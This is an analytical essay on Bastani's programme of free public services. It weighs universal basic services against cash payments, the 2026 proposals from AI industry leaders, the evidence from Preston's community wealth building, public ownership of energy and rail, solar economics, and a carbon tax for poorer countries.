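Adult social care is hard to provide free because it needs so much labour. In the TED talk, Bastani imagines an ordinary day in 2100, when the main character still works four hours a day in a centre for the elderly, "one of the few labour-intensive industries that's still around". By his own forecast, then, care would not benefit from the falling costs that are supposed to make free services affordable. It may even become more expensive relative to other services, because carers' pay has to keep up with wages in industries where machines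 have raised output.

UCL's 2017 costing left out adult care. According to openDemocracy's *Universal services more effective than a Universal Basic Income, argues new report*, a follow-up report from the same institute added it, along with childcare, but Standing notes that the follow-up put no figure on care for the elderly. He cites a parliamentary estimate of £14 billion a year to make personal care free in England, plus £15 billion to restore services to their level before austerity. Unpaid carers do work worth an estimated £132 billion a year, and a free service would presumably take over some of it. Germany lets people choose between free care services and cash. Three-quarters take the cash, even though it is worth less, because it lets relatives look after them at home.

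Bastani replies that an ageing country "can't afford not to" provide care publicly. He notes that the United States spends 16% of GDP on healthcare, while Britain spends 10% and gets better results. That is good evidence for public health systems, but a single public buyer could save on much less of the cost of care, because most of it is carers' time. A care service may still be worth having, since families already pay for care, directly or through lost earnings, but it would need a growing share of taxes however cheap solar power became.

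### Income and ownership in the AI debate of 2026

The heads of AI companies have mostly proposed cash or shares. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should first try to slow job losses, for instance with wage insurance and tax incentives to keep staff. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support. He suggests a UBI paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, and mentions universal capital accounts as another option.

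Amodei and Bastani disagree about how to spend the money but largely agree on where to find it, since both would tax capital more. UCL's plan relied on income tax, but automation threatens the wages that such a tax depends on. Portes and colleagues warned of this themselves, expecting the state to depend more and more on a few high earners who could avoid or resist paying.

Elon Musk goes further and predicts a "universal high income", with no poverty and no need to save (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Housing is a difficulty here too, because even if everyone's income rises together, the best-located homes still go to the highest bidders.

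Sam Altman of OpenAI told The Atlantic in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own. Knight writes that Altman now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces. This is closer to Bastani's question of who owns the machines, although a dividend from a fund is still cash that a tenant could lose to her landlord. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, lists a third possibility that looks much more like UBS: wealth taxes that pay for childcare, elder care and healthcare.

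The American group OpenResearch tested cash payments in its Unconditional Cash Study, which gave about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Mureithi (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, drawing on an Al Jazeera report. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than a control group. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some of the gains in wellbeing faded after the first year.

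The small drop in hours is evidence against the fear that free money ends work, and Bastani, who wants more leisure, would hardly object to it. The spending pattern gives both sides some support. Recipients spent much of the money on things that UBS would supply, so officials may not need to choose for them, but they also spent a good deal on things that free buses and housing would not have covered. The health result fits Bastani's view that cash is a poor substitute for services. It does not show that free healthcare would have done better, because the trial compared recipients with people who did not get the $1,000, not with people who got services of the same value. And 1,000 recipients are far too few to affect a city's rents, so the trial could not test whether landlords would raise rents to capture a payment that every tenant received.

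## Public ownership, local economies and state-led decarbonisation

In chapters 10 and 11 of his book (pp. 201–236), Bastani discusses who would supply, own and fund free buses and public housing. He proposes measures for towns, national governments and relations between rich and poor countries. All of them aim to break with neoliberalism, his name for the policy order that governments have built since about 1980 on privatisation, outsourcing and markets.

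### Keeping public money in town

Bastani proposes municipal protectionism, which means restricting public contracts and lending to firms that meet local or social criteria. In a passage that Quillette quotes, he suggests that some contracts might be open only to firms within about ten kilometres, or to firms that are worker-owned, offer organic products or run on renewable energy. State-owned local and regional banks would face limits on how much and where they could lend, and would favour worker-owned businesses and clean energy.

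Bastani's model is Preston, a city of about 140,000 people in Lancashire, north-west England. After a £700 million city-centre redevelopment fell through, the council tried community wealth building, which steers public spending and ownership towards local and worker-owned firms. *How we built community wealth in Preston* is an account by the Centre for Local Economic Strategies (CLES), the think tank that advised the council. The council began with "anchor institutions", large organisations that are unlikely to move away, such as the county council, the university, two colleges and a housing association. In 2013 CLES traced what each of them paid its 300 biggest suppliers. Together the institutions spent about £750 million, of which only 5% went to organisations in Preston.

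The institutions then looked for contracts that local firms could plausibly win. Dennis and Stanley (2023) report in *The de-globalisation of capital?* that the institutions split large contracts into smaller lots, simplified the paperwork and publicised the work better. Where the city had few suitable suppliers, as in catering, the council encouraged new cooperatives. It also paid its own staff the Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, and urged other employers to do the same. According to CLES's figures, the institutions were buying far more locally by 2016/17.

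| Where the money went | 2012/13 | 2016/17 |
|---|---|---|
| Preston | £38.3m (5%) | £112.3m (18.2%) |
| All of Lancashire, including Preston | £288.7m (39%) | £488.7m (79.2%) |

The percentages imply that total spending fell from £750 million to about £617 million, so they exaggerate the change a little. But local spending also rose in pounds, by £74 million in Preston alone.

Bastani says this money had a multiplier effect as people spent it again in the city. Suppose the council pays a local caterer £1, and she and each later recipient spend a share *r* of what they receive in Preston. Total local spending is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.3, the first £1 produces £1.43 of local spending, and Preston's extra £74 million would produce about £106 million. If *r* is 0.6, the totals are £2.50 and £185 million. The lower value is more plausible for a small city, where the caterer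 probably buys her vegetables from a national wholesaler. CLES also counted suppliers that only had a branch in Preston when it calculated the city council's own local share, so some of that money may have left the city at the next step.

### One town's gain, another town's loss

The multiplier also applies to the town that loses the contract. If a caterer in Burnley loses the £1 contract and *r* is the same there, Burnley loses £1.43 of spending while Preston gains £1.43. The Quillette reviewer asks why the north of Preston shouldn't stop trading with the south if keeping money in the city makes it richer. The Economist made the standard objection in 2018 that a local firm may win a contract over a better one from the next town, and that Britain as a whole would be poorer if every council bought this way.

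In *Beyond Municipal Protectionism*, an article for the magazine Stir to Action, Guinan and McKinley (2020) reply that this argument assumes every area is already working at full capacity. In a town with unemployed people and empty workshops, a new contract can put both to use. They add that when a contract moves from a multinational headquartered in a tax haven to a local cooperative, the local benefits may far outweigh the loss to shareholders. They also want councils to count the cost of unemployment and abandoned buildings, which a comparison of bids leaves out.

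Their reply works if the losing firm is in a prosperous city or the money would have gone to a tax haven, but not if the loser is another poor town. The towns nearest Preston seem to have gained, since £126 million of the extra £200 million that the institutions spent in Lancashire went to places outside Preston.

Dennis and Stanley deny that community wealth building is protectionist. It uses no tariffs or import quotas, any conditions apply to local firms too, and local bidders in Preston still had to compete on value and quality. They regard "protectionist" partly as a slur against state intervention. They do criticise the approach for having no clear way to redistribute money between towns. A city with a teaching hospital and two universities can redirect hundreds of millions of pounds, while a former mining town may have little more than a council and a college.

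This defence fits Preston much better than Bastani's proposal. A ten-kilometre limit would exclude an outside firm however good or cheap it was, and Bastani himself calls the policy protectionism. He could keep most of what Preston did and drop the distance rule.

### What happened to wages and health

The best-known evidence on the results is *The mental health and wellbeing impact of a Community Wealth Building programme*, published in The Lancet Public Health by Rose, Daras and colleagues (2023). They matched Preston's 86 small neighbourhoods with 430 similar ones elsewhere in the North and Midlands, then compared how mental health changed in each group between 2011–15 and 2016–19. They had wage and life satisfaction figures only for the whole city, so they combined data from 16 similar local authorities into a "synthetic" Preston to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

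Median wages were £38 a week (11%) higher than in the synthetic Preston, with a plausible range of £7 to £62. Life satisfaction was 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale. Doctors prescribed 3% fewer antidepressants than expected and depression was 2% less common, but hospital attendances for mental health problems did not change significantly. In *Understanding the differential effects on employment of a community wealth building programme*, Rose, Daras and colleagues (2025) later analysed 95,476 survey responses and estimated a gain of four percentage points in the employment rate, with the largest gains among disabled people and almost none among graduates.

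These are large effects for a change in purchasing, and Preston is a single city. Its university announced a £200 million campus investment in 2015, just as the comparison period began. Median wages in Preston also started well below those in the comparison areas, so some of the rise may be catching up. One of the researchers works for CLES, which helped design the programme.

The strongest reason for caution comes from the same research group. In *The health and health inequalities impact of a place-based community wealth initiative*, Barr, Rose and colleagues (2026) used data from councils across England to estimate the usual effects of extra local spending. On that basis, Preston's additional £74 million would have raised low-paid workers' wages by about £4.50 a week and employment by one percentage point, compared with estimated rises of £35 and four percentage points. The Living Wage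 and events unrelated to the programme may each explain some of the difference.

Barr and colleagues found no evidence that buying locally costs councils more. However, councils may choose local firms for particular kinds of work, and the test designed to account for this was too imprecise to rule out a large extra cost or a large saving. They also couldn't compare the quality of what councils bought.

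Preston therefore offers encouraging evidence for local purchasing combined with better pay, but little evidence for worker ownership, which Bastani wants to favour. The growth of cooperatives was modest. Interviewees told Barr and colleagues that large institutions ran the programme from the top, with few openings for residents or small groups. This supports Oli Mould's worry that communities are missing from Bastani's politics. The Democracy Collaborative, which campaigns for the approach, accepts in *The Preston Model and the future of the Community Wealth Building movement* (2026) that ownership, land and local finance were less developed than procurement. The local elections of May 2026 left no party in control of Preston's council, so the programme now lacks a secure majority. Scotland has meanwhile adopted community wealth building as national policy and legislated for it.

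### Outsourcing, banks and interest rates

Nationally, Bastani wants the public sector to stop outsourcing and employ its own staff. The Quillette reviewer says he has no view on whether a hospital should hire its own cleaners, because the answer depends on the price, the contractors and the hospital's managers. But this leaves out the part of the risk that the state still carries when it outsources services it cannot let stop. When Carillion, a big British contractor, collapsed in January 2018, the government had to keep its school meals, hospital cleaning and prison maintenance going.

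A complete ban would conflict with Bastani's local policy, though. If schools and hospitals employ all their own cooks, a catering cooperative can't win contracts from them. He could avoid the conflict by keeping continuous services in-house and buying goods and construction work from local firms, but he would have to specify which work belongs in each category.

The Quillette reviewer expects Bastani's banks and contracts to produce patronage, nepotism and waste, and compares them with Venezuela's. Spanish and German savings banks are closer comparisons. Spain's regional savings banks, many of them influenced by local politicians, lent heavily to property developers and needed a rescue after 2008. Germany's public savings banks also lend mainly in their own areas, but they have lasted, and a joint scheme supports members in trouble. A bank that lends only in one town needs that kind of support,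 because many of its borrowers can be ruined at once if a big employer closes.

Bastani would also have central banks aim for "rising wages, high productivity and affordable house prices" instead of low inflation. These aims can conflict, because a central bank works mainly by changing interest rates. Cutting rates encourages firms to hire, which helps wages, but it also lets buyers borrow more and bid up house prices. Raising rates does the reverse. New Zealand's government told its central bank in 2021 to take house prices into account, and prices fell only after the bank raised rates to fight inflation. Building homes, which Bastani also proposes, is a more direct way to make them affordable.

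### Public rail and energy in Britain

Britain has since adopted Bastani's rail policy, at least for passenger trains. Conservative governments took over Northern, Southeastern and TransPennine Express between 2020 and 2023, after private operators failed. Labour then passed a law in 2024 to take over the remaining franchises as their contracts ended, starting with South Western Railway in May 2025. Private companies still own most of the trains and lease them to the operators, and they run freight and some long-distance services. Passengers still pay fares, whereas Bastani wants transport to be free.

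In 2024 the British state bought the body that balances the electricity grid, and in 2025 it set up Great British Energy, a publicly owned investment company. The government gave the company and its nuclear counterpart £8.3 billion for the current parliament, or roughly £1.7 billion a year. It estimates that a clean power system by 2030 needs about £40 billion of investment a year, so private firms will own most of the new infrastructure.

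Bastani wants the state to do much more of this, and the economics of solar power help to explain why. Nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start, so the interest rate matters a great deal, and governments can usually borrow at lower rates than companies. If a farm costs £1 million and lasts 25 years, an owner who borrows at 4% must repay about £64,000 a year, while one who borrows at 8% must repay nearly £94,000.

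Private investors also have good reason to fear abundance. On a sunny afternoon, enough solar farms can push the wholesale price of electricity to zero or below, an example of extreme supply. A state that wants cheap power can accept this more easily than a firm that needs a return. But the state can instead guarantee private developers a fixed price. Britain has done this for more than a decade, and private developers have built most of its offshore wind farms on those terms. The choice between public ownership and guaranteed prices depends on who should take the risk and keep the later profits.

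### Is there enough clean energy?

Several critics doubt that renewables can deliver what Bastani promises. *Fully automated luxury barbarism*, the Radical Philosophy review, points to physical limits: an ordinary solar cell can convert at most about a third of the sunlight that reaches it, and a wind turbine can capture at most 59% of the energy in the wind. These limits cap the efficiency of each device, but not the number that can be built or their price. Solar panels roughly halved in price between 2019 and 2025, while their efficiency rose only slightly. The review also suggests that solar panels depend on rare earths, but standard silicon panels contain none.

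Bastani's forecast for the cost of solar power and storage has held up better than his critics' doubts. Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, warned that solar prices might stop falling and that Chinese factories made the panels with coal power. Prices kept falling, and within about two years a modern panel produces as much energy as was used to make it. Storage, which solar needs at night, has become cheaper too. The research firm BloombergNEF put battery packs for the grid at $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 45% less than a year earlier.

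Levy's objection is harder to answer. He writes that Britain uses only about a quarter of its fuel to produce electricity, and that the rest goes on transport, heating and industry, where almost nothing had changed by 2019. He also complains that gas supplied far more of the country's electricity than wind. By 2024 each supplied about 30%, and Britain had closed its last coal power station. Electric cars have since passed a fifth of new car sales worldwide. They also need much less energy than petrol cars, which waste most of their fuel's energy as heat, so clean electricity does not have to replace every unit of fuel. Steel, which Levy mentions, and cement remain difficult to decarbonise.

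The Radical Philosophy review also disputes Bastani's claim that British energy use has fallen by 2% a year since the turn of the millennium. It cites emissions rather than energy use, arguing that Britain's carbon footprint fell by only 0.5% to 1% a year once imported goods are included. Global totals avoid the problem of imports because they count emissions wherever goods are made. The Global Carbon Project estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, up 1.1%. However, the think tank Ember found that solar and wind output grew by more than world electricity demand in the first half of 2025, so fossil-fuel generation fell slightly.

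Cheap solar has slowed the growth of emissions, but they have not yet started to fall. Bastani's public investment would add clean supply, but cutting emissions also requires closing power stations and replacing boilers that still work, which voters may experience as a loss.

### A carbon tax for poorer countries

Internationally, Bastani proposes taxing the carbon emissions of high-GDP countries at $25 a tonne and giving the money to poorer countries (p. 222). High-income countries emit roughly 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, so the tax would raise about $300 billion a year at current emissions. If "high-GDP" meant large economies rather than rich ones, China would also pay, and the total would roughly double.

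At the 2024 UN climate talks, rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, from private as well as public sources. Bastani's tax would raise that much public money straight away. But about $120 billion of it would have to come from the United States, which left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. Revenue would also shrink as emissions fell, while poorer countries would still need money to repair flood damage and build sea walls.

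At this rate, the tax would be more useful for raising money than for discouraging emissions. It would add about six cents to a litre of petrol, and European power stations already pay more than twice as much per tonne. A low rate suits a politician who has promised voters luxury, but it means most emissions cuts would have to come from public investment.

### Who would own the machines

In 2015 Bastani told the Guardian that he wanted full automation and "common ownership of that which is automated". Under his programme, a public bus company would own its driverless buses and a cooperative would own its ovens, but no measure would transfer ownership of the patents, software or AI models that they rent from other firms. The AI fund that Bernie Sanders backs would go further by giving the public shares in the AI companies themselves.

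Bastani suggested to Huck that the public could own data and use it "in the citizen's interest", but admitted that nobody should expect a state with so much information to act benevolently. As safeguards, he proposed checks and balances, along with public investment in cryptography and in making data anonymous. He did not say which body would hold the data, or whether a company that had already trained its software on it would owe the public anything.

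Automation can weaken the Preston Model when the software comes from outside the area. Suppose a local firm and those it pays spend 60p of each pound in town, mostly through wages. If they automate and send 30p of that to a software company in California, *r*, the share spent locally, falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the total local spending from each public pound falls from £2.50 to £1.43. A council could therefore lose much of the benefit even if it always bought from local cooperatives.

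Worker ownership is also limited because the more fully a firm automates, the fewer workers it has to own it. If a hundred drivers own a taxi cooperative and replace themselves with driverless cars, they can share the profits and stop driving, but someone who would have joined a year later gets neither a job nor a share. A cooperative can therefore spread the gains from automation widely only if people who have never worked there can own part of it.
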